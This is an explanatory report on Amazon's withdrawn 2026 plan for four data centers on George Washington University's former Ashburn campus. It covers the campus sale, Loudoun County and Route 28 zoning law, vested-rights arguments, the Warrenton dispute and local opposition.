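# Amazon's cancelled data centers on the George Washington University campus in Ashburn, Virginia

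## The campus, its sale to Amazon and the four planned buildings

On 20 October 2026, Phyllis Randall, chair of the Loudoun County Board of Supervisors in Virginia, announced that Amazon would withdraw its plan for four data centers on a university campus in Ashburn, in the outer suburbs of Washington, D.C. Amazon had bought the campus from George Washington University early that year for $427 million, and it will keep most of the land. According to Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026), the company will give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing. It will also ask the county to rezone the rest for homes and other uses. The new zoning would bar data centers.

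### Why data centers gathered in Ashburn

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. People use the servers for tasks such as streaming shows, booking doctor's appointments and routing 911 calls, according to an Amazon handout about a project in Frederick County, Maryland. The servers run day and night and turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat. A large data center therefore needs heavy cooling equipment and usually a nearby substation, which steps high-voltage electricity down for local use. According to the same handout, the developer of the Frederick County site chose the area partly for its power and water infrastructure and its zoning.

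Ashburn also had the early internet's wiring. An internet exchange is a place where separate networks connect and hand over traffic directly, which engineers call peering. One of the first, MAE-East, started up in Northern Virginia in the early 1990s, and telecommunications companies ran fiber-optic lines to it. A company that puts its servers near an exchange can reach many networks over short links with little delay, and each company that does so gives the next one more to connect to. *Washington DC Data Centers*, a sales page from the exchange operator Equinix, describes the company's sites in the area, several of them in Ashburn, as "the largest peering point in North America". That description is promotional, but data centers do cluster in the region. Fortune (2023) reported, using a regional technology association's figures, that Northern Virginia had more data centers than the next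 five largest American markets combined.

Loudoun also attracted data centers with its abundant power, according to *Amazon AWS*, Data Center Map's trade directory entry. This probably describes the early years better than the present. By the summer of 2026, residents were objecting to the industry's forecast growth in power and water use, according to *Amazon data center campus plan for Ashburn hits Loudoun opposition* (JoJack, 2026). From about 2010, Virginia also exempted large data centers from sales tax on their servers, a substantial saving for owners who replace the machines every few years. Loudoun had its own reason to want more of this equipment, because it collects property tax on it.

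Loudoun County's economic development staff had spent 14 years studying and marketing sites to attract data centers, according to a county land study (Loudoun County, 2022). By then, land for development had become scarcer, and staff wanted to identify which places were inappropriate for data centers as well as which were suitable.

As land became scarce, companies began replacing existing buildings with data centers. GlobeSt (2023) described Amazon's plans to demolish nine office buildings on three sites and build five data centers totaling nearly a million square feet. One, on Nokes Boulevard in Sterling, was to be a two-story building of 312,000 square feet. A half-century of suburban office park construction had left Loudoun with many low-rise properties near fiber and power. To a buyer who wants the land, a university campus with labs, classrooms and lawns is not very different from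 an office park.

Amazon was already one of the largest owners in the area. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, opened its Northern Virginia operation in 2006. *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (Hong, 2026) cites a company figure of more than $63 billion invested in Loudoun since 2011 and a county count of approximately 233 data centers with about 56.5 million square feet of space. The four campus buildings would have added between 1 and 2 percent to that, and the dispute over them was far more about their location and how they were approved than about how much they would add.

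### Four zoning terms

Zoning rules divide a county into districts and set out what owners may build in each. Much of the dispute was about which procedure applied to the campus.

A use is *by right* when the existing zoning allows it. County staff must then approve a plan that meets the written rules, even if neighbors or the elected supervisors oppose it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the campus's zoning allowed office complexes, research and development, and certain kinds of manufacturing. An owner could therefore have built another office building there by right.

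A *special exception* is permission for a particular land use. It requires public hearings and a vote by the Board of Supervisors, which can refuse it. Since 18 March 2025, companies have needed a special exception to build a data center in Loudoun County's main industrial districts, according to *Phase 1*, the county's summary of recent changes to the rules.

A *site plan* is the detailed drawing of buildings, roads and utilities that staff check against the zoning rules. In neighboring Fairfax County, a developer who wanted to replace warehouses with four data centers needed both a special exception and a site plan. In July 2022, according to Northern Virginia Magazine, the Fairfax supervisors voted to let the buildings exceed the ordinary height limit. The county then took up a site plan for the first phase, which covered parking areas, landscaping and security fencing. The special exception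 was a political decision that could have gone either way, while the site plan review was mostly a matter of checking drawings.

*Rezoning* changes how a piece of land may be used, and it also requires a Board vote. Data Center Dynamics reported on a group of Loudoun landowners who wanted to turn their rural residential land into an industrial park with room for three data centers. The Planning Commission, which reviews such requests before the supervisors do, narrowly supported them. The project still needed the Board's approval, and residents of the neighboring estate opposed it.

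A special exception or a rezoning would have given residents a hearing and the supervisors a veto over the campus project. Amazon instead chose a by-right site plan, which allowed neither, relying on a county ruling from 2000 that treated data centers as offices.

### How the university sold the campus

George Washington University, whose main campus is in the Foggy Bottom neighborhood of Washington, opened the Virginia Science and Technology Campus in 1991 on 50 acres donated by Robert H. Smith, a trustee and the president of a construction company. By 2026 the university ran more than 20 degree and certificate programs there, including those of its nursing school, along with 17 research labs, centers and institutes. *AWS Plans 800,000 sq ft Data Center Campus at GWU Site* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that around 850 people worked on the campus and that it also held the university's own main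 data center. Amazon's proposed data centers differed from that one in scale and purpose.

The university needed money. Its president, Ellen Granberg, spoke of a structural deficit, in which regular spending exceeds regular income year after year. Enrollment had fallen, operating costs had risen, and staff had gone without merit raises that year. The land had also become very valuable. George Washington University's *Campus Transition*, a question-and-answer page for staff and students, describes the sale as a chance to profit from the region's "rapidly rising land prices".

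Commercial Observer's *Amazon Pays $427M for 122-Acre NoVA Campus* gives the property's assessed value, from deed records, as $107.3 million, so Amazon paid about four times that amount. Assessments often trail the market where prices are rising quickly, and the article treats such a premium as normal for Northern Virginia. But Juli Briskman, the county supervisor whose district includes the campus, took the price as a sign that Amazon meant to build data centers, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Briskman Flags Data Center Risk at Former GWU Campus*. Amazon's filing in July confirmed that it did.

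County officials had heard rumors of a sale well before it happened. In WTOP's *Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW*, Buddy Rizer, Loudoun's executive director of economic development, complained that he had spent four or five months trying to get a meeting with the university about the rumors. Briskman said that neither the university nor Amazon had spoken with her before the sale.

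The sale closed on Friday, 27 February 2026, and Granberg announced it later that day in a letter to the university community, *Announcing the Sale of GW's Virginia Science and Technology Campus* (George Washington University, 2026). Granberg did not name the buyer or disclose the price, citing confidentiality provisions in the sales agreement.

The buyer and the price stayed secret over the weekend. On Monday, 2 March, The GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper, used public land records, where deeds are filed, to identify the buyer as Amazon Data Services, an Amazon subsidiary, and the price as $427,299,350. Kronzer (2026), in *Amazon Data Services purchases GW’s Ashburn campus for $427 million*, credits the Hatchet with breaking the news on the social network X. A university spokesperson confirmed both facts the same day, as Shepardson of the Reuters news agency reported. Ellen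 Scully-Russ, a former professor at the university, later told Fortune (2026) that the students had the buyer and the price "by the end of the day", but it took them three days.

(Some accounts date the purchase to 2 March, which is the date in the property records. Granberg's letter is clear that the sale closed on 27 February, so the later date is probably the one on which the county recorded the deed.)

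Quartz's *In Ashburn, Virginia, campuses don’t just educate. They appreciate* cites a report in the Hatchet, the student newspaper, that the deed allows a "data or information technology center" on the site. Only the county can decide what the zoning allows, so the clause did not give Amazon planning permission. But a seller can use a deed to forbid a use it dislikes, and the wording suggests that the university knew when it signed that the buyer might put a data center on the land and did not try to prevent it. Amazon confirmed the purchase but said nothing definite about its plans. Its spokesperson promised that any development would involve community input and "transparent public processes", according to *GW sells Ashburn campus to Amazon subsidiary for $427M* (Janney, 2026).

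The agreement lets the university keep programs on the campus rent-free for up to five years. Baxtel's *Amazon*, an entry in a directory of data centers, gives March 2031 as the end of the arrangement. *Officials form committees, hire outside firms to guide Virginia campus transition* (Harte, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the university had set up two committees and hired outside firms to plan the move. Officials acknowledged that some programs might go to Foggy Bottom but had not decided where everything would go.

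The trustees resolved to put "a significant portion" of the proceeds into a new endowment, whose investment income is to pay for research, teaching and student financial aid. Another part went to a one-time bonus for eligible faculty and staff, which Granberg distinguished from the merit raises they had not received.

The sale was not meant to balance the budget, and Granberg acknowledged in the letter that it does not fix the causes of the deficit. Universities commonly spend 4 to 5 percent of an endowment each year. If the trustees had invested the entire sale price, it would have yielded perhaps $17 million to $21 million a year. That is less than half of the $46.5 million in reductions from the previous year in the university's fiscal 2027 budget, as reported by JoJack.

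### Amazon did not abandon the purchase

When the data center plan fell through in October, some coverage wrongly implied that the sale had too. Chowdhury's *Amazon walks away from $427 million Virginia data center deal* (2026) has this mistake in its headline. A photo caption in Hong's article states more explicitly that Amazon "will no longer go through with its purchase" of the campus.

By the time of the October deal, Amazon had owned the land for almost eight months. The $427 million it paid was for the land and did not include the cost of building data centers. The deal does not return the campus to the university or the money to Amazon. Amazon gave up its plan to build data centers on the site, along with about a fifth of the acreage.

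### The site plan of 28 July 2026

Amazon filed its site plan on 28 July 2026 under the name Bridgefield Tech Center. The drawings showed four two-story data centers and three multi-story parking garages. *Amazon Plans 4 Data Centers on George Washington University's Loudoun Campus* (Roth, 2026) reports that three of the data centers would have stood north of George Washington Boulevard and west of University Drive. The fourth would have stood across the boulevard, east of Presidential Drive.

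Published figures for the size of the project differ by a factor of two. Roth, citing the Loudoun Times-Mirror, a local newspaper, describes the buildings as "spanning about 400,000 square feet". JoJack gives more than 800,000 square feet of data center space, a figure that Oladimeji traces to Briskman. The smaller number probably measures the ground the buildings would cover and the larger one their floor space, since a two-story building has about twice as much floor as footprint. Neither article confirms this. If so, the four buildings would have averaged a little over 200,000 square feet of floor space each, less than the building Amazon planned on Nokes Boulevard. The larger figure is better for comparisons with other projects because developers normally quote floor space.

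Sources disagree on the acreage, though little in the dispute depends on it. Most accounts give 122 acres, and the widely quoted price of $3.5 million an acre is correct only for that figure. JoJack, citing property records, reports 111 acres, which would make the price about $3.85 million an acre. The smaller figure may leave out a parcel or the land under roads, but that is a guess.

On either figure, Amazon proposed to build rather sparsely. The Fairfax project, with its four data centers, has 2.14 million square feet on 60 acres, about five times as much floor per acre as the Ashburn plan. Amazon's own earlier proposal for Bristow, in neighboring Prince William County, had about twice as much per acre as Ashburn, with 900,000 square feet on 60 acres, WTOP (2022) reported. The land alone in Ashburn would have cost Amazon around $530 for each square foot of data center. Perhaps the company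 thought a site so close to the exchanges was worth that, or perhaps it hoped to add more buildings later. The four buildings in the July filing are consistent with either explanation.

In a statement to JoJack, Amazon called the filing a "concept site plan" and the first formal step in a lengthy review. It said it would not start building until the university had moved out completely, which might not have been until 2031. Companies do not usually file plans five years before they can build, but Loudoun's rules were changing. That same month, the supervisors had voted 6 to 1 to have staff prepare a temporary halt on new data center applications, and an application filed early might avoid any new restrictions.

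Amazon asked for by-right approval, which was also the quickest route open to it. Briskman described this as an administrative process with no Planning Commission review, public hearings or Board vote.

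## How the plan could be approved without a public vote

In most of Loudoun County, a new data center now needs a special exception from the Board of Supervisors. Amazon could hope to avoid one because the campus lies in the Route 28 Tax District, where landowners pay an extra tax for road building. In return, state law keeps older and looser zoning rules in force on their land. Amazon's case for by-right approval relied on those rules and the 2000 determination, in which a Loudoun official treated data centers as offices.

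### The road tax and the 1972 ordinance

Route 28 is a highway that runs north past Dulles International Airport into Loudoun. On 21 December 1987, the supervisors of Loudoun and Fairfax counties created a tax district to pay for widening it and building ten interchanges, according to Loudoun County's *Route 28 Landowners Advisory Board* page. The state's transportation secretary and supervisors from both counties run the district, and twelve taxpayer representatives advise them.

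Under current state law, counties can create such a district only if landowners petition for it. The petitioners must own at least 51 percent of the commercial and industrial land in each county, measured by area or assessed value. In the Code of Virginia's *Purpose of chapter* (1997), the legislature described the arrangement as "long-term land use protection in exchange for the payment of special taxes". A developer might help pay for a road in the hope of building offices beside it. Without the protection, the county could collect the tax and later forbid the offices.

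A county can promise a newer district this protection for at most 20 years, under the Code of Virginia's *Jurisdiction of counties and officers, etc., not affected* (1997). Owners along Route 28 have better protection because the legislature wrote a separate rule for districts created before July 1992. The Code of Virginia's *Creation of district; extension of term of district* requires commercial and industrial zoning rules in those districts to remain "at least as permissive" as they were on the day the district began. The rule covers permitted land uses, density, building heights, setbacks, parking and open space. The protection ends on 1 July 2037, or earlier if the district pays off its debts.

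In December 1987 this land was under Loudoun's 1972 zoning ordinance. The Board has since adopted newer ordinances, most recently in December 2023, but staff still apply the 1972 ordinance to land in the district unless the owner has given up the old rules. The Board can loosen those rules, but can tighten them only if the owner asks or if it must do so to comply with the Chesapeake Bay Preservation Act, the federal Clean Water Act or other state law. Passing a stricter county ordinance would not meet the last exception, because a county ordinance is not a state law.

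Loudoun County's *Zoning Ordinance Rewrite Change Highlights* describes two ways an owner can voluntarily leave the old ordinance: a zoning map amendment, which is an ordinary rezoning, and the Zoning Conversion in the Route 28 Tax District (ZRTD), a procedure created for this purpose. Either way, the owner waives the district's protections and comes under the current ordinance.

The county seems to have wanted more owners to convert. A Loudoun County document about the corridor, written after the Board adopted a new plan for it in March 2011, discusses owners' incentives to see conversion as "a viable trade-off". In September 2022 the Board considered a committee's proposals for limiting data centers. It approved most of the zoning proposals but not a change to the conversion process, and told staff to look for alternatives, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County, Virginia, Board Revises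 Data Center Policies and Regulations* (2022), a law firm's note to clients. Owners could therefore still choose which ordinance applied to them.

When a county rezones district land from commercial or industrial to residential use at the owner's request, it must collect a lump sum equal to the present value of the road taxes it expects to lose. Under the Code of Virginia's *Agreements with Commonwealth Transportation Board*, the rezoning is void if the owner does not pay. Amazon may therefore owe this payment on any part of the campus that the county rezones for homes.

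The campus was still under the 1972 ordinance when Amazon bought it. Under the current ordinance, it is in the Planned Development–Research Development Park zoning district, where the supervisors ended by-right approval of data centers in 2023 with Briskman's support. According to Blue Ridge Leader, that change did not apply to the campus because of the Route 28 agreements.

### How data centers came to count as offices

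A county's zoning administrator interprets its zoning rules and issues formal rulings on their meaning, called zoning determinations. In 2000, Loudoun's administrator determined that data centers were office buildings, according to *Data Center Boom* (Murph, 2026) in the D.C. Bar's magazine. Owners could then build data centers by right wherever the 1972 ordinance allowed offices.

Comparing a data center to an office was more natural in 2000 than it is now. MAE-East, an early internet exchange, operated out of an office building in Tysons Corner, in Fairfax County. A room of servers in an office building had little effect on the neighbors, but a modern data center has a lot of machinery and few desks.

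The ruling mattered little while companies could find industrial land. Michael Turner, vice chair of the Board of Supervisors, told Murph that this land began to run out in 2015. Companies had also been buying sites in office parks, which planners had meant to be "nestled in among residential neighborhoods". By 2022 they were building on parcels they had bought years earlier. Turner's account is somewhat self-interested, since it presents the Board as caught unawares. But he also acknowledges that the county did not update its zoning ordinance between 2003 and 2023, when most of the industry's growth occurred.

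The supervisors made one relevant change in that period. In 2014 they defined "data center" as a separate use and allowed it by right in 5 of the county's 41 zoning districts. But the county still had the 2000 determination and the 1972 ordinance for land along Route 28 on file.

Amazon argued that the 1972 ordinance applied to the land, that the campus's zoning allowed offices, and that the county had ruled that a data center was an office. If those points are accepted, staff have little discretion over such a plan, as Loudoun County had told residents worried about by-right data centers.

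### Why the March 2025 vote left the campus in doubt

On 18 March 2025 the supervisors voted 7 to 2 to require a special exception for data centers in every zoning district that had allowed them by right. Data Center Dynamics (2025) reported that Kristen Umstattd and Caleb Kershner voted against the change. The Board also amended the county's comprehensive plan, which guides later zoning decisions, to change data centers from a favored use to a "conditional" use in several kinds of area.

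By a narrower vote of 5 to 4, the supervisors let some pending projects continue under the old rules, a practice known as grandfathering, so at least two of those who wanted to end by-right approval must have opposed the exemption. The county had 22 data center applications under review. Tony Howard, president of the local chamber of commerce, supported grandfathering but wanted the required distance from homes to stay at 200 feet instead of rising to 500. Some residents objected to any exemption, citing the cost of the power lines and other infrastructure that data centers need.

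The terms, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers* (2025), were these:

- The owner had filed the application before 12 February 2025, the date of the Board's public hearing.
- The site was more than 500 feet from any home.
- The owner "diligently pursued" the application through the county's review.
- The owner made no substantial modification, which included enlarging the data center's floor space by more than 5 percent.

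Projects closer to homes lost the exemption and needed a special exception, as Schneider and Stolley (2025) explained to their law firm's clients in *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development*.

None of this could help Amazon, which bought the campus a year after the cutoff and filed its site plan more than 17 months after it. But Amazon could argue that it did not need grandfathering, because the March 2025 rules had never applied to the campus. State law forbids new restrictions on protected uses in the Route 28 district until as late as 2037, and replacing by-right approval with a discretionary vote restricts what an owner can do. So if the 1972 ordinance allowed data centers on the campus before the rules changed, it still allowed them afterward.

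Many descriptions of the March 2025 vote are too broad because they leave out the exception for land under the 1972 ordinance. Schneider and Stolley wrote that the vote had eliminated by-right data centers within Loudoun County, and Murph likewise wrote that it ended all such development there. Both are fair summaries for most of the county.

After the sale, county officials disagreed about whether Amazon needed the Board's approval. In March 2026 Rizer told WTOP that data centers could not be built on the campus by right and that Amazon "would have to come before the Board of Supervisors". Rizer did not expect it to get the votes. Briskman, who was equally opposed to the project, warned residents that spring that Amazon could build by right. Their emphasis differed because Rizer was stating the county's position to a company that might sue it, while Briskman was trying to get the Board to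 study the site. Briskman's warning seems more accurate under the law at the time, because the 2000 determination was still in place.

### The opinion of 30 July 2026

On 30 July 2026, two days after Amazon filed, the county's current zoning administrator, Teresa Miller, issued an opinion that the 2000 policy was obsolete. JoJack reported that Rizer had asked for the opinion.

If Miller was right, a data center was no longer an office under the 1972 ordinance. Amazon would have had to fit its buildings under another use allowed on the campus, such as research and development, or ask the supervisors for permission. The opinion also avoided the main legal obstacle to tightening the rules, because state law protects the old zoning text and Miller had not changed it. The outcome of the dispute would have depended on whether an official can take away a protected use by reinterpreting the text.

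The county has a good argument based on dates. State law preserves the rules in force when the district began in December 1987, and the 2000 determination came more than twelve years later. The determination was one administrator's reading of the ordinance and was never part of the bargain with landowners, so on this view Miller was free to correct it. The ordinary meaning of "office" also helps the county, since most people would not use the word for a building full of servers. The supervisors also recognized data centers as a different kind of building when they gave them their own definition in 2014.

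Amazon could answer that an interpretation explains what the existing text means rather than adding a new rule. If "office" in the 1972 ordinance included data centers in 2000, it included them in 1987 too, and state law protects that use. The 2014 definition would not change this, because the supervisors could not use a newer ordinance to narrow what the 1972 one allowed, then or in 2025. Amazon could also say that landowners had paid the road tax for decades in return for stable rules, and that they would get little of that stability if the county could shrink the list of allowed uses by redefining the words in it.

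The word "obsolete" is awkward for the county because it suggests that the 2000 determination was once right, yet the text it interpreted has not changed since. Miller could have said that the determination was wrong from the beginning. That would have been a simpler position on the campus, but it might have raised questions about the data centers that companies had already built as offices. If the county considered the determination obsolete because of the 2014 definition, it would have needed to explain how that definition could restrict land under the older ordinance.

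Virginia courts presume that a zoning administrator has interpreted an ordinance correctly. The presumption would have helped Miller, but a 1988 Virginia decision, *Hladys v. Commonwealth*, limits it to cases without bias or improper conduct. Amazon would surely have pointed to the timing and to the source of the request, an official who had spoken publicly against the project since March. That is weak evidence that Miller was biased, because zoning administrators issue opinions when people ask for them, and the filing had made the question urgent.

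The outcome on this point is hard to predict. The county's reading fits the word "office" better, but about 26 years of the county's own practice and a statute written to keep rules from changing both supported Amazon.

### When an owner can hold a county to an earlier decision

Even if a court had agreed with Miller about the meaning of "office", Amazon could have argued that the county had changed its mind too late. Two provisions of Virginia law protect landowners in this position.

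The better known is section 15.2-2307 of the state code, on vested rights. A vested right protects a landowner's project from later changes to the zoning. To get one, the owner must meet three conditions:

1. The owner has the benefit of a "significant affirmative governmental act", still in effect, that allows a specific project.
2. The owner relies on that act in good faith.
3. The owner takes on extensive obligations or substantial expenses in diligent pursuit of the project, because of that act.

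Qualifying acts include a special exception, the approval of a final site plan, and a zoning administrator's written determination that the owner may use the property for a specific purpose. Filing an application is not enough, because the government has not yet acted.

Section 15.2-2311(C) more directly limits officials who change their minds. After 60 days, no zoning administrator can reverse a written decision if the person harmed by the reversal has "materially changed his position in good faith reliance" on the decision. The exceptions are decisions obtained through fraud or an official's malfeasance. Even a mistaken decision can bind the county. In *Board of Supervisors v. Bowman* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Virginia found that landowners can acquire vested rights by relying on an administrator's erroneous determination, but only in limited circumstances.

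So a county can withdraw an old ruling for the future, but it may not be able to apply the withdrawal to an owner who has already acted on the ruling. Amazon's best-documented attempt to use these protections was in a dispute elsewhere in Northern Virginia.

### Amazon's dispute with Warrenton

Warrenton is a town in Fauquier County, southwest of Loudoun. In August 2021 its council changed the zoning to allow data centers on industrial land with a special use permit from the council, the town's equivalent of a special exception. Amazon bought 41 acres there six weeks later. On 14 February 2023 the council voted 4 to 3 to grant the permit.

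A group of residents sued on 16 March 2023, arguing that the permit and the 2021 zoning change were invalid. That December the court dismissed most of their claims but kept for trial the claim that the council had not properly adopted the zoning change. The town's zoning administrator approved Amazon's site plan in April 2024. Ten residents and a group called Citizens for Fauquier County then filed a second suit challenging the site plan. In January 2025 the parties to the first case agreed to a court order that barred further permits and construction until that case ended.

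In July 2025, before the court ruled, the council removed data centers from the uses it allowed on industrial land. It did not formally cancel Amazon's permit, and the town maintains that the change applies only to future projects. Amazon did not want to depend on that, so it asked the zoning administrator, Heather Jenkins, to confirm that its rights had vested. Jenkins declined in October 2025, saying the courts first had to decide whether the approvals were legal.

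Amazon appealed to the town's Board of Zoning Appeals, which hears challenges to zoning administrators' decisions. In *Statement of Justification in Support of Appeal*, Todd (2025) argued on Amazon's behalf that the company met all three conditions. It had a permit and an approved site plan, both specifically for a data center. Because of them, it had spent at least $3.5 million on work that included felling trees, testing soil, hiring a general contractor and starting to order generators and steel. Some of that work took place in the month between the permit and the first lawsuit, so in Amazon's view its rights had vested before anyone sued.

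Todd also argued that filing a lawsuit should not stop rights from vesting. The statute requires only that the approval "remains in effect", and no court had struck the permit down. Otherwise, opponents could block any project by filing a weak case, which Todd called "a type of heckler's veto".

In *Response to Amazon Petition for appeal of Zoning Administrator's Determination*, Petersen (2025) argued on the town's behalf that Amazon could not have relied on its approvals in good faith, because it did the work knowing that residents were challenging them. Petersen also argued that the permit was void from the start if the council had adopted the 2021 change improperly. Finally, Petersen maintained that the January 2025 court order barred Jenkins from helping the project forward, and that a favorable ruling would do so.

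Amazon seems to have the better reading of the statute on lawsuits, because the three conditions contain no exception for approvals that someone is contesting. Its argument about the month before the suit is weaker than it looks, because the $3.5 million covers spending after both approvals and Todd does not give a separate figure for that month. The town has a stronger case if the court finds the permit void, because Amazon would then have to show that an approval with no legal force can still create rights. *Bowman* may allow that but does not guarantee it.

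Petersen raised another concern relevant to Loudoun. If Jenkins confirmed Amazon's rights, that ruling might itself count as a new governmental act, which Amazon could rely on even if the court later threw out the permit. A zoning administrator's written answer can matter as much as the ordinance it interprets, and a county that dislikes an old answer has good reason to correct it before an owner builds anything.

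When Petersen wrote on 15 December 2025, Amazon had a permit and an approved site plan but no confirmed right to build. Its appeal was undecided, and the trial over the 2021 zoning change was due to start on 9 March 2026, almost three years after the residents sued. Amazon had meanwhile leased data center space in another locality. Todd put the extra cost at tens of millions of dollars.

### How strong a claim Amazon had in Ashburn

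Amazon had much less to rely on in Ashburn than in Warrenton, as a comparison under the three conditions shows.

| Condition | Warrenton | Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| Official act for a specific project | Special use permit and approved site plan, both for a data center | A general ruling from 2000; a site plan that staff had not approved |
| Good faith | Approvals came first, but residents sued a month after the permit | Bought the land after the 2000 ruling, but also after the Board had voted to end by-right data centers |
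| Spending because of the act | At least $3.5 million on the project | $427 million for the land, before Amazon had filed a plan |

The missing approval was probably the most serious problem. Loudoun County has told residents that vested rights depend on the "nature and specificity" of an earlier approval by the Board. The 2000 determination did not come from the Board, and published accounts describe it as a ruling on data centers in general. The statute also accepts a zoning administrator's written determination, as Amazon could point out, but the determination has to concern a specific use of the landowner's own property. The 2000 one does not seem to have mentioned the campus.

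Good faith would have been easier to defend, because buying land for a use the law allows is not bad faith, even if local politicians would like to change the law. Amazon could also have cited Briskman's warning that the 1972 ordinance made by-right development possible, although Briskman gave it only after the sale. However, Amazon certainly knew that the supervisors disliked new by-right data centers, and Briskman said that the Board had already opposed data centers on this site in particular.

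Amazon's spending is harder to judge. It paid more than a hundred times as much for the campus as it said it had spent on the Warrenton project. If it paid a premium because it expected to build data centers by right, the purchase might count as reliance on the 2000 determination. But Amazon still has the land and can sell it or use it for something else. It had also promised not to start construction until the university left, so it probably hasn't spent much on the buildings.

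Amazon's stronger claim was probably under the 60-day rule. The 2000 determination was far more than 60 days old, and Amazon had materially changed its position by spending $427 million. The county could reply that Miller had not reversed a decision about Amazon's land, because there had never been one. It could also argue that the rule protects people who acted on a decision made for them, not a company that bought land a quarter-century later. The central question for this claim would have been whether a general ruling can protect a later buyer.

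Amazon could instead have left reliance aside and argued only that Miller had misread the 1972 ordinance. If it had won on that point, it would not have needed a vested right, because the zoning in force would already have allowed the buildings. This seems the better option, because it would have kept the case on the meaning of the ordinance and the Route 28 bargain, and away from what Amazon knew and spent.

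### What a challenge would have involved

To contest the opinion, Amazon would have gone first to Loudoun's Board of Zoning Appeals, which is separate from the Board of Supervisors. Virginia normally gives an owner 30 days to appeal a zoning administrator's decision, so the deadline would have been the end of August 2026. The losing side could then have appealed to the county's circuit court and then the Court of Appeals of Virginia. Waiting for staff to reject the site plan before appealing would have been risky, because an owner who misses the deadline usually cannot contest the decision later.

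There might first have been an argument over whether Miller's opinion was a decision Amazon could appeal, because Miller had issued it to Rizer and staff had not yet ruled on the site plan. An owner in that position usually appeals anyway, to protect its rights.

Amazon does not appear to have appealed before it withdrew the plan. Alnwick (2026), in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*, writes that residents and officials fought the project "to avoid a lengthy legal battle", which suggests that none had begun. If so, no appeals board or court has decided whether Miller was right. The question still matters to other owners of office land in the Route 28 district who have kept the 1972 ordinance.

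A long case would not necessarily have delayed construction, because the university could stay until 2031 and a dispute as long as the one in Warrenton could have ended by then. If the university had stayed the full five years, Amazon would then have had at most about six years before the Route 28 protection of the old rules ended in July 2037.

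## Who opposed the data centers, and how well their objections hold up

Amazon sought by-right approval, which involved no public hearing or vote, so its opponents relied on press statements, petitions, a request for a new legal opinion and a proposal to halt data center applications across the county. Two of the most prominent opponents were county officials, Juli Briskman and Buddy Rizer. Rizer was an unlikely opponent because he had brought the data center industry to Loudoun.

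### The campaign from March to October 2026

Rizer's work on data centers earned him the nickname "godfather of data centers", according to JoJack. In March he told WTOP that they had been "a godsend" for the county's finances, but that the county would fight to keep them off the campus. He repeated his objections on 12 March at a real estate agents' conference. If higher education had to leave, he wanted research and development there, such as robotics or drones, or a mixed-use district like One Loudoun, across Route 7. He also offered to help Amazon find other options. In July he asked the zoning administrator for the opinion that the 2000 determination was obsolete. Because Rizer opposed the plan, Amazon could hardly dismiss the opposition as general hostility to data centers.

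Briskman represents the Algonkian District, which includes the campus, and has opposed rezonings for new data centers since taking office in 2020. Blue Ridge Leader reported that in the spring she announced she would ask the Board on 7 April to order a study of data centers' effects on the site, including their power needs. When Amazon filed its site plan in July, she promised to "fight it every step of the way". That month she also proposed the countywide pause on new applications. In States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026), she said residents had "basically been begging us to do something" about the industry's growth.

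Phyllis Randall, the Board's chair, negotiated with Amazon in meetings that included the county administrator and the county attorney in the weeks before the October announcement. She wanted to rule out both data centers and "infrastructure that could support data centers", according to Williams (2026), in *Amazon Cancels Data Center Plans for GW Campus*. Ruling out the infrastructure matters because a substation on the land could have served data centers nearby.

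Residents had begun complaining soon after the sale. In FOX 5's *George Washington University signs nearly $500M deal with Amazon*, resident Sherri Turkol compared data centers to mushrooms because "they just keep popping up everywhere". More residents objected after the July filing, according to WTOP's *‘Concrete jungle’* (2026).

Two petitions from this period concern other proposals and were not part of the campaign. *Stop the data center development in Ashburn Village*, which residents started on 27 May, opposes a data center at Russell Branch Parkway and Ashburn Village Boulevard and has at least 3,050 signatures. *Amend Loudoun County Zoning Laws* asks the supervisors to ban new data centers everywhere in the county. Its organizers also want to rule out special exceptions, because they do not trust future Boards to refuse them. This goes further than Briskman, who objected that Amazon's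 plan would not need a Board vote.

Students at the university also opposed the plan, according to Potomac Local News. Staff were more immediately concerned about where their jobs and labs would go. The university held a town hall for campus faculty and staff on 3 March, the day after the student newspaper named Amazon as the buyer, according to GW Today's *GW Leaders Discuss Sale of Virginia Science and Technology Campus* (2026). More than 300 people attended another on 9 June. GW Today's *VSTC Transition* (2026) reports that some smaller units could move from summer 2027, but the nursing school and other large units would stay until at least summer 2028. Both meetings were about relocation, so attendance is not evidence of opposition to data centers.

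Polls measure public opinion better than petitions, whose signers are self-selected. In a Washington Post–Schar School poll in the spring of 2026, about a third of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, down from about two-thirds in 2023. The poll did not ask about the campus, but the drop suggests that Loudoun's officials were following a statewide change in opinion.

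Amazon's defenders mostly argued for the industry as a whole. Antoine Harden, who works in AI, told FOX 5 that the technology was already part of everyday life and bringing in revenue. Michael Turner, the Board's vice chair, told Murph that when callers complained that data centers were ugly, supervisors used to point to the county's low taxes. Briskman accepts that money from data centers has paid for schools and housing, but says residents no longer think it makes up for the harm.

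### Whether the county or the state was to blame

County and state politicians could each blame the other for the campus's situation. Virginia has no statewide rules on where data centers may go and lets local governments decide. But the legislature had frozen the zoning rules in the Route 28 Tax District, so the county supervisors could not simply apply their 2025 reform to the campus. Virginia's State Corporation Commission also approves transmission lines and sets electricity rates, and its Department of Environmental Quality issues air permits for generators.

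The legislature considered many data center bills in its 2026 session. According to Murph, it passed one that lets the commission decide whether to shift more energy costs onto data centers. It put off until 2027 a proposal to pause construction.

The county bears more of the blame for the dispute over the campus. State law preserved the 1972 ordinance, but a county official made the 2000 determination, and the county did not correct it until Amazon had filed. If the county had corrected it before the sale, Amazon would have had a much weaker case for by-right approval, and might have paid less for the land or not bought it. Briskman fairly called the policies behind Amazon's application "outdated", but they were largely the county's own.

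### The objections to this site

Briskman said that replacing the campus with data centers would be "a profound loss for our community". But the university had already sold the land and would have to leave within about five years, whatever Amazon built, so stopping the data centers could not keep the nursing school in Ashburn.

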